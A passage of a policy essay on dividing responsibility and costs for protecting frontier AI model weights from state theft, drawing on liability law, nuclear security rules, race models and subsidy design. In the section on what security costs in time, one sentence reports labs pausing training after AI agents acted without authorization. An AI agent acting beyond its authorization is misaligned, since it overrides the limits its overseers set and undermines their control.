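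Some families sued anyway. The airlines argued that they owed no duty to people on the ground and could not have foreseen that hijackers would fly planes into buildings. In 2003, the federal judge Alvin Hellerstein rejected both arguments and let the cases go ahead, reasoning that a crash was a foreseeable result of careless screening. He also held that neither the terrorists' intent nor heavy federal regulation of screening removed the airlines' duty. Because Congress had moved most of the cost to taxpayers, the ruling affected the law more than the airlines' finances.

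The liability cap that Congress passed after the attacks could lead the next vital industry to expect similar treatment, though it can't have made airlines careless beforehand. In the previous section's example, a breach would cost the lab $10 billion and make it liable for another $20 billion of harm to others, so it spent $816 million on security. If it expected Congress to cap that liability at $2 billion after a disaster, it would spend about $498 million, and the chance of a breach would rise from 2.9 to 4.6 percent.

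The SAFETY Act of 2002 limits liability in advance. A company that sells an anti-terrorism product or service can ask the Department of Homeland Security to review it. If the department designates the technology, the seller's liability for a terrorist attack cannot exceed the insurance that the department requires it to carry. If the department also certifies the technology, which is a higher level of approval, courts presume that the government contractor defense protects the seller. A victim can overcome that presumption only by proving that the seller deceived the department in its application. The Act also protects customers who use the technology.

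The review gives a seller a reason to build something that works, but after approval, taking extra care does little to reduce what the seller could lose in lawsuits until the approval comes up for renewal, normally after five to eight years. The protection for customers can also be broad. After a gunman in one of its Las Vegas hotels killed dozens of people at a concert in 2017, MGM Resorts argued in court that the act shielded it from liability because the concert's security contractor held a certification. MGM later settled with the victims for up to $800 million, so the courts never ruled on the argument.

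A lab guarded by a certified contractor might try the same argument. It would probably fail after an ordinary theft of weights, because the act covers attacks meant to cause mass destruction, injury or other loss, and quietly copying files isn't obviously such an attack. Labs could easily ask for the act to be extended to espionage, and the extension would have the same weakness.

### How nuclear law divides the duty

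Nuclear regulators have had to decide how much a private company should do to defend against a foreign state. Their starting point is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), usually cited as 10 CFR 50.13. It does not require a company applying to build or run a plant to provide protection specifically against attacks or sabotage by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". When it was written, officials worried that Cuba might attack plants in Florida. The rule is still in the federal code, in eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*.

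Applied literally to AI labs, this rule would excuse them from defending against exactly the attackers that SL5 is for.

Plants nevertheless have armed guards because another rule defines the attackers they must be able to repel, known as the design basis threat. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) describes these attackers by what they can do, regardless of who sends them. They may come in several groups through several entrances, be willing to die, have help from an insider, use vehicle bombs on land or water, and attack computers. Details such as their numbers and weapons are secret. The commission chose the largest force it thought private guards could reasonably handle.

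That standard leaves stopping an air attack to the military, but the company that runs the plant must still prepare to limit the damage. Some 820 of the comments on the rule asked for steel barriers around plants or similar protection against aircraft. The commission refused, reasoning that active defense would need weapons such as anti-aircraft missiles, which belong with the armed forces. It had already ordered plants to prepare to keep the reactor and spent fuel cool after a large fire or explosion, in case an aircraft got through.

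Industry representatives wanted a firm upper limit on the threat guards had to defend against, arguing that any increase would conflict with the 1967 rule. The commission disagreed and kept the power to raise the requirement if threats changed or private guards became more capable. It also expected guards to keep fighting a force stronger than the requirement covered, with what it called a "graded reduction in effectiveness".

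Other commenters asked for a clear boundary between the company's duty and the government's. The commission thought a fixed boundary was neither possible nor desirable, and preferred that companies, police and federal agencies plan together so that their efforts overlapped. It also rejected calls for federal guards, because it had no legal authority to impose them and thought that having two groups with different bosses both responsible for the reactor's safety in an attack would confuse the chain of command. A government-run security force inside a lab could cause the same confusion, and after a breach the force and the lab's own staff could each say that the other had been in charge.

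Overlap works only if someone checks that the company is doing its part. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets the security requirements inside a plant's boundary. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014) reports that how strict these requirements are and how well the commission enforces them has been a significant issue in Congress, especially since 2001. The commission has also staged mock attacks on plants since 1991. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the commissioners voted to phase out staff-led mock attacks by 2028. Plants will then run their own exercises while the commission's staff watch.

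In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed looser security rules in *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026). Plants would have to provide "reasonable assurance" of protection instead of "high assurance". The commission considers the two phrases equivalent, and plants would still have to detect and defeat attackers. Edwin Lyman, a longtime critic of weak nuclear security, disagrees about the effect, and his group, the Union of Concerned Scientists, warns in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that owners could dismiss their armed responders and rely on the local police.

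The commission expects the package to save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. That estimate includes savings from changes to drug testing and paperwork as well as guards, so it doesn't measure how much security spending would move to the police. The proposal still shows that the division of duties is open to political pressure decades after the government set it. An executive order directed the commission to cut unnecessary burdens on reactor owners, and regulators would face similar pressure to lighten the duties of an AI industry that the government wanted to grow.

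### What regulators could still demand of a lab

A lab would still have duties under state law if the government paid for its security, or even ran it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from theft. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks. Those developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

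A public subsidy would leave these duties unchanged, but government operation of the security could leave them with little practical effect. If the Department of Energy guarded the weights, the lab could describe that arrangement in its framework, and a breach caused by the department's guards would not show that the lab had broken its promises. California officials could not fine the department. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so a contract that kept security arrangements secret might override some of the duty to disclose them.

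Reporting rules have gaps even when the lab runs all of its own security. SB 53 treats a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A spy who copies the weights and does nothing visible with them might never trigger a report.

The fines are too small to change a lab's spending much. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. If every breach led to one maximum fine, the lab in the worked example would spend an extra $25,000 a year on security, on top of its $450 million. The laws are more likely to work by creating a public record, because a lab that has published its security practices will find it harder to claim that the government was responsible for them.

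Mitch and colleagues outline a much stronger regime, in which federal law would hold developers of high-risk models to standards that include protection against states. This is roughly the opposite of the 1967 nuclear rule. Government testers would try to break in, and regulators could impose rising penalties or suspend a lab's operations. Mitch and colleagues think that, of the options they compare, this one would provide the most security and burden the industry the most. It would help with moral hazard because regulators could penalize weak security before a theft, when the lab could not yet blame someone else for the result.

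Gekker and colleagues suggest a safe harbor for verified best practice. This would weaken a lab's incentives if the standard were low, but could strengthen them if the standard were high. In the earlier example, a lab that is liable for $20 billion of other people's harm spends $816 million on security. Suppose a safe harbor removes that liability if the lab meets a security standard.

| Cost of meeting the standard ($m) | What the lab does | Chance of a breach |
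|---|---|---|
| No safe harbor | Spends $816m | 2.9% |
| 500 | Meets the standard and stops | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | Meets the standard and stops | 2.4% |
| 1,450 | Meets the standard and stops | 1.7% |

Escaping liability is worth so much to the lab that it would pay even the $1,450 million that is best for society. This depends on the lab facing serious liability outside the safe harbor. If victims would struggle to win in court anyway, the lab gains little from a safe harbor and won't do much to qualify for it. It also depends on credible verification. If government paid for the measures, wrote the standard and certified that the lab had met it, the officials involved would have their own reasons to find the lab compliant.

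Gekker and colleagues also mention safe harbors for companies that share information about incidents in good faith. Protecting a lab from punishment for its report encourages it to come forward, but need not protect it from liability for the breach itself. A law that did not separate these two protections could let a lab escape the consequences of poor security by promptly reporting the theft.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI opposed "blanket safe harbors from responsibility" and supported keeping companies accountable for severe harms. It wants a federal law, built on the California, New York and Illinois laws, that requires annual independent audits, incident reports and protection of unreleased weights. This law would override state laws on the same risks. OpenAI also wants CAISI, the federal center that tests AI models, to evaluate the most capable models before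 release but have no power to block them, so that the developer remains responsible for the decision to release a model.

That is a better position than one would expect from a lab looking for someone to blame. Still, opposing blanket safe harbors leaves room for narrower ones, and a position paper doesn't bind the company in court. The reporting duty is also loosely worded. It covers incidents "involving deployed models", including unauthorized access to weights. Read literally, it would not cover the theft of a model the lab had not yet deployed, which may be the one a foreign state wants most.

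### Whether the public would accept the excuse

Experiments show that people can shift blame by handing a decision to someone else. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher put people into groups of four. The first person could split the money fairly, with 5 points each, or unfairly, with 9 points each for themselves and a second person and 1 point each for the other two. The first person could also let the second person decide. One of the two people who would lose from the unfair split could then pay to reduce the others' earnings.

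When the chooser picked the unfair split directly, the chooser took most of the punishment. When the chooser delegated and the second person picked it, the second person took most of the punishment, even though the chooser still got the same 9 points. People also delegated more often when they knew they could be punished. So avoiding blame was part of why they delegated, as it might be for a lab that invited government to run its security.

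The experiment differs from a security breach, though, because the second person chose to be unfair and profited from it, whereas an agency that failed to stop a thief would have wanted to succeed. A study of a failing public service is closer in that respect. In *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure*, Oliver James and colleagues (2016) asked about 1,000 people online about badly maintained streets in England. Some learned that local politicians managed the work, some that a private firm did it under contract, and some learned nothing about who was in charge. People blamed politicians more if they learned that the politicians managed the work themselves, but learning that a private firm did it did not reduce the blame.

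Contracting out moves work from government to a company, the reverse of what would happen at a lab. If the result carries over, customers would keep blaming the company they gave their data and money to, regardless of who supplied the guards. Together, the two experiments suggest that people blame whoever they think made the decision that mattered, and that formally transferring the work doesn't always change their minds about who that was.

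In 2023, hackers linked to China got into the Microsoft email accounts of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, using a digital signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts under the Department of Homeland Security, investigated and faulted Microsoft. Its 2024 report, *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*, concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and called the company's security culture inadequate. The board found that Microsoft had failed to retire the old key, had not noticed the intrusion until the State Department reported it, and had left an inaccurate public explanation uncorrected for months.

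Microsoft was blamed for the breach even though the attacker was a state. Its president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every problem in the report. Microsoft also tied part of its executives' pay to security. Public blame pushed the company to make changes that a court or regulator might otherwise have required, and it seems to have worked fairly quickly.

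The case is weaker evidence about a lab whose security the government runs. Federal agencies were Microsoft's customers and had no part in protecting the stolen key. If they had stored it, the board's federal members would have been judging their own colleagues, and Microsoft would have had a much better excuse. The conclusion also depended on having a board to investigate. Without an independent investigation, the lab and the agency can each give their own account of a breach. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions at American phone companies.

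### Where the line could go

Some responsibility should shift from labs to the government. A lab can't impose sanctions on a foreign state, expel its diplomats or threaten to retaliate, and holding the lab liable for the lack of a deterrent would not create one. Gekker and colleagues want the government to decide in advance how it would respond to sabotage or the theft of model weights, because it has made no clear commitment to protect privately owned AI systems.

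Deterring attacks would also lead a lab to spend less on security, but it would still make a breach less likely. Suppose deterrence halves the chance that a state attacks the lab in the first example. The lab then cuts its spending from $450 million to $304 million, the same cut it would make if an excuse let it shift half its loss to government. The excuse would raise the yearly chance of a breach from 5 to 7.1 percent, while deterrence would lower it to 3.5 percent because half of the attacks would never happen.

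A government can't deter an attacker it can't identify. Gekker and colleagues think that US agencies usually work out who was behind a major cyber operation, but find it harder to prove in public. This also matters for liability, because if labs were excused from defending against states, every breached lab would have a reason to blame one, and the evidence might stay secret for years.

The nuclear approach of describing what an attacker can do avoids much of this problem. A third possibility is to hold responsible whoever ran the defense that failed. The three rules give different answers when a foreign state steals a model:

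| How the state got in | Rule based on who attacked | Rule based on the attacker's abilities | Rule based on who ran the failed defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stolen password, with no second login check | Government | Lab | Lab |
| A hidden flaw in the lab's chips that only a top state could exploit | Government | Government | Lab |
| Federal guards who forgot to lock a door | Government | Lab | Government |

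A rule based on who attacked excuses the lab for the stolen password, which it could have stopped cheaply, and would also have excused Microsoft. A rule based on abilities holds the lab responsible for the failures of guards it didn't employ, while a rule based on who ran the defense holds it responsible for an attack that no company could have stopped. Holding the lab responsible only when both the abilities rule and the defense rule would do so gives a sensible answer in all three cases.

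The required level of protection might start at about SL4, given the evidence about what private money can achieve. It would have to change as attackers improved and as tools once available only to governments came onto the market. The nuclear commission has reviewed threats with intelligence and law enforcement agencies since 1979, and AI would probably need an equivalent review at least once a year.

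Responsibility would be hard to assign if a spy passed government vetting, got a job at the lab and copied weights that the lab had left open to too many employees. The government and the lab would both have failed, and a rule that made either one wholly responsible would give the other a reason to be less careful. The lab would have to stay liable for giving out too much access even though the government had cleared the spy.

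Some duties should stay with the lab whoever runs the security, just as nuclear plants kept the duty to limit the damage from an air attack. The lab knows best which models are dangerous, what a thief could do with them, and how to limit the harm after a theft. It should also have to tell the government about any weakness it notices in the government's protection, and lose its defense against liability if it doesn't. The Supreme Court put the same condition on military contractors.

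## Whether cheaper security makes labs race harder

Cheaper security may make a lab more active as well as more careful, and the extra activity could cancel out some or all of the benefit.

### How many projects a subsidy adds

Suppose a lab ranks its projects from most to least profitable, and the nth project earns 100 − 2n. Each project costs 40 to run and 10 to protect from theft. The lab keeps adding projects until the next one would lose money, so it stops at the 25th, which earns 50 and costs 50. If the government pays for security, a project only has to earn 40 to break even, and the lab runs 30 projects.

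The expected number of thefts is the chance of theft per project multiplied by the number of projects. If a lab runs 30 projects instead of 25, the expected number falls only if the chance per project drops by more than a sixth. At a 6 percent chance per project, the lab could expect 1.5 thefts from 25 projects, and the chance would have to fall below 5 percent for it to expect fewer from 30.

How far the chance has to fall depends on how much the lab stops paying:

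| Security cost per project | Projects if the lab pays | Projects if government pays | The chance of theft per project must fall by more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29 | 30 | 3% |
| 10 | 25 | 30 | 17% |
| 20 | 20 | 30 | 33% |

A lab that now spends 2 per project would add only one project if the government gave it protection worth 20, because it would save only the 2 it was paying. So public money for SL5, which labs probably wouldn't buy on their own, should add little activity compared with today. But if a rule made the lab pay the 20 itself, it would cut back to 20 projects, a slowdown that a subsidy would not produce.

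A fixed grant, unlike one that grows with the number of projects, gives a profit-maximizing lab no reason to expand, because the 26th project would still earn 48 and cost 50. A lab short of cash might expand anyway.

Models can also do harm without being stolen, for example by helping a user build a weapon, and guards at a data center don't prevent that. Suppose each project carries a 3 percent chance of such an accident and a 6 percent chance of theft. If the lab goes from 25 projects to 30, the chance of theft now has to drop by more than a quarter for the expected total of thefts and accidents to fall, because the extra projects bring extra accidents.

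Counting projects is a crude way to measure theft risk. A thief who gets into a lab's network may take several models at once, and losing the best one may do most of the harm. The risk may then depend more on how soon the lab builds a model that would be dangerous to lose than on how many models it builds.

### Three models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing.

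When the teams know each other's capability, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead is 0.3 and e is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of 0.6. The runner-up could win only by cutting its safety to just under 0.3, which would give it an expected payoff of just under 0.3. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so cutting safety isn't worth it. If the lead shrank to 0.1, the leader would have to cut its safety to 0.2 to stay ahead.

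Safety slows these teams down but takes no money, so funding would change nothing unless it could restore the lost speed. Armstrong and colleagues don't analyze what happens when safety slows teams less, but their reasoning extends easily to that case. If safety slowed teams half as much, a leader with a lead of 0.1 could choose a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2. In this model, reducing the slowdown never raises the total risk, because exactly one team wins and no one can add projects.

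The model leaves out theft, since only the winner's own AI can do harm. But if a thief copied the leader's work, the leader would have a smaller lead and less room for safety. Armstrong and colleagues also find that teams usually take more risks when they know how capable their rivals are. They suggest that teams could secure their private knowledge when enmity is high, but warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

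*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, models a race between states in which safer technology can raise the total risk. Two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology, and the more a state knows, the more powerful a version it can build. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, if it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is the most likely to win the race but also the most likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. A state that waits long enough will master the technology and can then deploy it with no risk.

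In their low-enmity example, one state starts ahead. If the most powerful version of the technology has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states can settle on waiting, then using the weaker version if the state behind catches up. If the chance is below about 17 percent, both deploy the most powerful version immediately. With the example's other numbers, cutting the chance per deployment from 22 to 16 percent raises the total chance that the race ends in disaster from about 4 to about 17 percent. Even if the chance per deployment fell to 5 percent, the total would be slightly above 5 percent, still higher than the roughly 4 percent before the improvement.

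This is risk compensation, which means taking more risks because each has become less dangerous. Stafford and colleagues distinguish it from moral hazard, but government help with security could cause both.

Risk compensation is less of a problem when rivals are more hostile. Such rivals deploy the most powerful version of the technology even when it is very dangerous, so making it safer doesn't change their behavior and total risk falls. If labs already develop models as fast as they can, better security can do little to make them more reckless.

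Whether this result applies to theft depends on the thief. Stafford and colleagues count uncontrolled proliferation among the shared dangers, and mention criminals who stole and used cyberweapons that the US government had developed. A lab might hold off on developing a model because criminals could steal it, then go ahead once its security improved, which is the same kind of risk compensation. If the thief is the rival state and it was behind, it catches up, which in Stafford and colleagues' model can make the race either safer or more dangerous.

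Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, bring money into the race. Each lab buys computing power and divides it between performance (x) and safety (y). Its performance is

p = B × x^β

and its safety is

s = A × y^α / p^θ

Here s is the odds against a disaster, so an s of 9 means a 90 percent chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive the lab is, and α and β measure how fast safety and performance grow with computing. The key number, θ, measures how much harder a model becomes to keep safe as it gets more capable. The lab with the higher performance is more likely to win the prize, but nobody gets it if there is a disaster.

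Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper computing makes a disaster more likely when labs are identical and θ is greater than α/β. Labs buy more computing for both safety and performance, but above this threshold, the performance gains make safety harder by more than the extra safety work can offset. If safety and performance both grow with the square root of computing, the threshold is θ = 1. They checked the result by solving the model numerically for many parameter values, but did not prove it mathematically.

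The price in the model covers all computing, so the result fits a lab that spends the money it saves on chips, or one that gets cheap computing at a government-built site, better than it fits a subsidy for safety alone. The same equations can also model a safety-only subsidy. With two identical labs, α and β at one half, θ and B at 1, A at 10, a computing price of 1, and a disaster that costs each lab as much as the prize is worth, the chance of a disaster is about 17 percent. Halving the price of safety computing alone lowers it to about 14 percent, although the labs also buy about 20 percent more computing for performance. Halving the price of all computing leaves it at 17 percent, and the labs buy twice as much computing for safety and for performance.

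In the main version of the model, a lab can cause a disaster whether or not it wins the race. This fits theft, because thieves can also steal from a losing lab. A more capable AI system also attracts stronger attackers, so θ is probably above zero for security and may be high. If security funding ended up paying for chips, theft could become more likely. But the model leaves out how much a stolen AI system would help a rival.

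| Model | When cheaper safety raises total risk | Whether this applies to theft |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Never | Theft matters only by shrinking the leader's lead |
| Stafford and colleagues | When rivals deploy something they would otherwise have held back | Yes, if outsiders steal the model. It could go either way if the rival does |
| Jensen and colleagues | When all computing gets cheaper and θ is greater than α/β | Probably, if better models attract stronger thieves |

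A government could try to avoid this problem by helping only the most careful lab. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to one lab can make a disaster very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the subsidized lab can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy can backfire by making rivals cut corners to keep up. Helping a lab that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than the others often lowers safety overall.

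### Evidence from seat belts

The best-known claim about risk compensation comes from the economist Sam Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). The US government had required carmakers to install seat belts and other safety devices, and engineering studies implied that highway deaths would have been 20 percent higher without them. Peltzman found that the rules had not reduced deaths. Some data suggested that fewer car occupants but more pedestrians died, as one would expect if drivers who felt safer drove less carefully.

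Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) tested this idea in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*. American states began requiring seat belts at different times, so Cohen and Einav could compare changes in belt use and deaths across states. If belts made drivers reckless, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died where belt use rose. They found no significant increase in those deaths. Belts reduced total traffic deaths, although by less than the federal highway safety agency had assumed.

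Cohen and Einav's evidence is better than Peltzman's because they measured belt use and could separate the laws' effects from national trends. But it is only mildly reassuring about labs. Most drivers gain a few minutes at best by driving faster, while a lab that releases a model first may gain customers and investors. A lab also plans its training runs and can take better security into account, whereas a driver may hardly think about the belt.

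Risk compensation would cancel out better security completely, though, only if labs responded very strongly. In the project example, halving the chance of theft would leave the expected number of thefts unchanged only if the lab doubled its projects from 25 to 50. The 50th project earns nothing, so the lab wouldn't run it even if the government paid for all its security.

### Whether the money is large enough to matter

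The secure facilities that Nevo proposed would cost tens of billions of dollars. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion in combined capital spending for 2026, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). If the facilities cost $40 billion over five years, that would be $8 billion a year, or about 1 percent of the four companies' planned spending for 2026.

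The comparison is rough, because not all of the companies' spending is for frontier AI and some of the $40 billion would buy ordinary buildings and computers. Still, it suggests that a security subsidy couldn't speed up the industry much simply by adding money.

Government money for security could matter more to a single lab. In the earlier worked example, a lab that received a $300 million grant cut its own security spending by the same amount. If it spent all the savings on chips, the increase would equal about 1 percent of a $30 billion budget. If SL5 would take a third of a lab's budget, as Ladish guesses, government funding would spare the lab a huge expense, but it would speed the lab up only compared with having to pay for SL5 itself. No lab is known to be spending anything close to that now.

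A secure site could also speed up a lab by more than the site's price suggests if it came with something money can't buy quickly, such as a power grid connection. The lab would then get scarce computing capacity as well as protection, which is closer to the cheaper computing in Jensen and colleagues' model.

### What security costs in time

Strong security takes researchers' time as well as the lab's money. On a network with no outside connections, installing software can mean waiting for someone to inspect it and carry it in. A researcher who wants to examine a model's weights may need a colleague's approval first. If such rules slowed research by 10 percent, the lab would lose about five weeks of progress a year.

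Cash removes only part of the delay that security causes. A lab could hire more people to inspect software and approve requests, but its best researchers would still spend some time waiting. Help that makes security less disruptive would reduce the delay more, for example hardware that protects the weights without restricting what researchers can do, or faster vetting of new staff. Such help also tends to make a lab's own security spending more worthwhile, so the help that best avoids crowding out may also speed labs up most.

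In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main reason was to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei called it very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

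Anthropic seems to have held back a model until it could protect the model better, so risk compensation is a realistic possibility. If the government had helped get that protection ready by November, training might have started on time. But Amodei didn't say how much of the delay was due to security, and the work on alignment might have taken six weeks anyway. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training regardless, and outsiders can't easily check.

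Labs have also paused training for reasons unrelated to theft. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, and OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks, because AI agents had acted without authorization. These pauses suggest that labs don't always go as fast as they can, though it took serious incidents to stop them.

Delaying a training run may have little effect on the overall pace. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay applies to one large training run, and the company's other research continues. Lifland thought the true figure was slightly higher. If the estimate is about right, a subsidy that let Anthropic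 avoid the delay entirely would have brought those capabilities forward by only a few days.

Restrictions on how a lab uses its newest model could matter much more. Anthropic also plans, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimated that doing this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days.

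These figures all come from the same forecasting model, and Lifland stresses that they are uncertain, but they help show which kinds of security support might speed labs up. Suppose a lab kept each new AI model on an isolated network, away from most of its researchers, until it passed a security review. The review would work much like a waiting period. Government support that cut it from 14 days to two could then speed the lab up more than support that let one training run start six weeks earlier.

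### Whether better security gives labs room to slow down

Preventing theft could also make it easier for labs to slow down. A lab that takes six more weeks to test a model gives up part of its lead, and if a rival can steal the model, it may lose the rest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should slow down so that work on preventing risks can keep up. But in the follow-up, Amodei rejected a complete pause, partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. By Amodei's account, American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so one theft could wipe out the lead that makes slowing down seem feasible.

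A commenter on StanislavKrym's post speculated that something like this was already happening. Anthropic and OpenAI had made it harder for Chinese companies to copy their models by distillation (training a new model on another model's answers), so the two labs could worry less about being overtaken. The commenter thought this also strengthened the case for protecting the weights. This is a guess about the labs' motives, but the reasoning is plausible.

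It also fits the formula in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Suppose a leader has a lead of 0.6 and an e of 1, so its safety is 0.6. A theft that closed the gap completely would reduce its safety to zero. If good security prevented any theft but slowed the leader enough to cut its lead to 0.5, its safety would be 0.5 for certain. That is higher than its average safety without the security if the chance of theft is more than one in six. If government help removed the slowdown, the security would be worthwhile even at a lower chance of theft.

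However, an American lab that keeps out foreign spies can still lose its lead to a domestic rival if it slows down. Chinese companies can also catch up through their own research, so preventing theft saves only the part of the lead that theft would have taken. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down on their own.

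The American lead over China may be too short in any case. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and the lead is nowhere near that long. An agreement between countries would probably be necessary. Better security might make a delay of a few months less risky, but it couldn't replace such an agreement.

Protecting a lead could make a rival more reckless. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, when rivals are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind avoids risky technology unless it catches up. Preventing theft would help in that case by keeping it behind. But a very hostile rival that is behind, yet close enough to have a chance of winning, may deploy something dangerous because it sees no other way to win. It would be more cautious if it had caught up. Stafford and colleagues suggest reducing hostility rather than helping rivals catch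 up.

A longer lead slows development only if the leader uses it for caution. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader uses its whole lead for safety because it gains nothing from using it any other way. A real lab could use a longer lead to win more customers or to build the next model sooner.

The American government has presented speed as one of the benefits of its help. On December 8, 2026, the NSA said that its work with the labs keeps their technology secure and lets them develop it "at full speed with confidence", as Lotz reported. The agency had a reason to emphasize speed. According to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), the statement appeared to respond to reports that the NSA was considering sweeping restrictions on cryptography research, and that labs had paused work in the field under pressure from the agency. *NSA is teaming up with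 AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that the NSA did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow that research.

The statement therefore doesn't show that the NSA's help has made any lab faster. But it gives some reason to doubt that better security will slow development, because an agency helping to protect the labs' lead wants them to use that lead to keep going at full speed.

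## Payment rules that keep a lab's own money in the security budget

The lab in the worked example spends $450 million a year on security without outside funding, and cuts its own spending by a dollar for every unconditional dollar it receives. It has less reason to cut if the payment depends on how much it spends or how secure it becomes.

### Paying a share of what the lab spends

Under a matching subsidy of 25 percent, the lab pays 75 cents for each dollar of security. It keeps buying until another dollar saves it only 75 cents, so the formula becomes

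1 + az = √(avL / 0.75)

Total spending rises from $450 million to $527 million, and the chance of a breach falls from 5 to 4.3 percent. But the lab's own spending falls to $396 million. The government pays $132 million and gets $77 million of extra security spending, because the rest replaces money the lab was already spending.

Suppose the government pays the 25 percent only on spending above $450 million. The next dollar of security still costs the lab 75 cents, so total spending is again $527 million. The government pays $19 million instead of $132 million, and the lab's own spending rises to $508 million.

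A cap has the opposite effect. If the government pays 25 percent of the first $400 million, the lab collects $100 million but still pays the full price of its 451st million. Its total spending stays at $450 million, and it keeps the $100 million. GAO's *Tax Policy* (2009) likewise explains that capping a research credit below what a company would have spent anyway removes the whole incentive.

A 25 percent subsidy leaves the lab's spending far below the $1,450 million that is best for society. Reaching that level takes a subsidy rate of 8/9, because people outside the lab bear $80 billion of the $90 billion of harm. The lab then pays one ninth of the cost of security, the same share as it bears of the harm. The subsidy costs the government $1,289 million if it covers all spending, or $889 million if it covers only spending above $450 million.

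Against the top state attacker in the earlier example, the first dollar of security saves the lab only 50 cents, so a 25 percent subsidy, which still leaves the lab paying 75 cents, has no effect. At a rate of 87.5 percent, each dollar the lab spends buys eight dollars of security. The lab then responds as it did to help that made its spending eight times as effective. It spends $1,250 million of its own money, and the chance of a breach halves to 25 percent. A matching subsidy can therefore crowd in private money, but here it would cost the government $8,750 million a year. Intelligence or research with the same effect might be much cheaper.

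### A proposed tax credit

*AI Security Tax Incentive*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a 25 percent tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development. Axios reported that the group began pressing Republicans in March 2025 to put the credit in that year's budget bill. A developer would have to publish its findings and maintain a public safety policy. It would also have to spend more on qualifying research than it did the year before, which the proposal calls a maintenance-of-effort provision. The credit would expire after ten years.

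The proposal doesn't make clear whether a developer that passes this test gets 25 percent of all its qualifying spending or only of the increase. Haykel, writing for the group in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, says the test makes the credit reward new investment "rather than subsidizing existing investments". That is true only if the credit is limited to the increase. But Haykel's example applies the 25 percent to all $40 million that a hypothetical developer spends, and doesn't give the previous year's spending.

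In the example, the resulting $10 million then counts as tax-exempt income. At the federal corporate rate of 21 percent, that exemption would save the developer $2.1 million, while an ordinary $10 million credit would save the full $10 million. If the developer had spent $36 million the year before, a credit on only the increase would be worth $1 million.

If the credit covers all spending, the test hardly limits what the government pays. The lab in the worked example could raise its spending straight to about $527 million and then add a few dollars each year. The government would pay about $132 million a year, as it would with no test. The test would still discourage visible cuts, since a lab that spent slightly less than the year before would lose the whole credit. But it would not deter a lab that had planned to raise its spending from $450 million to $750 million from raising it by less.

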